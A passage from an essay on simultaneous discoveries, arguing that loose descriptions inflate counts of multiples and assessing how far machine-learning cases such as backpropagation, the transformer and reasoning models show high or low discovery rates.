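Loose descriptions can also make discoveries of different ideas look like multiples. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 cases for being imprecise about what counted as the same idea. Suppose the phrase "a way to train networks with several layers" covers 40 different methods, each with a discovery rate of 0.05. These rates add up to 2, so a historian who uses the phrase will find many multiples even though each method is rarely discovered.

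Closer inspection can also show that two famous simultaneous discoveries were different inventions. The University of California and the Broad Institute both sought patents on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and the patent office opened an interference, a proceeding to decide who invented something first. In 2017 the office's judges ruled that the two claimed inventions were separate.

Researchers have used different ways to judge whether two discoveries are the same. Bikard published four measures of how similar the papers in each pair are, so that others can set their own threshold. Hill and Stein counted two proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50 per cent similar, and got similar estimates of how much losing a race harmed researchers when they required 100 per cent. In machine learning, a historian could ask whether an engineer would build the same method from either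 text. A standard can also be too strict, since no two papers describe exactly the same program. It is best to choose the description of a method before counting its discoverers, because otherwise it is easy to adjust the description until the expected number appears.

### What the dated cases are worth

- Backpropagation: the three versions of 1985 are good evidence of a high discovery rate, which the date 1970 alone would hide.
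- Convolutional networks: counting the contest wins of 2011 and 2012 as two discoveries of a design from 1979 would inflate the evidence.
- Image captioning: the four systems of late 2014 may well be a true multiple, but shared sources could have raised the discovery rate.
- Variational autoencoders: the two papers come closest to the 25-to-1 case, and the method belongs in the low-compute half of the test.
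- Diffusion models: the work of 2019 makes this a multiple only under a loose description.
- The transformer: only one team is known to have found it, but the paper became public so quickly that this is weak evidence of a low discovery rate.
- Reasoning models: R1 and k1.5 both followed o1, so their shared release date has odds near 1 to 1 as evidence about the general idea.
- Mixture of experts: treating the launches of 2024 and 2025 as simultaneous discoveries would be pure inflation.
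- Multi-query attention: this is another candidate for the low-compute half of the test, with only one known discoverer.
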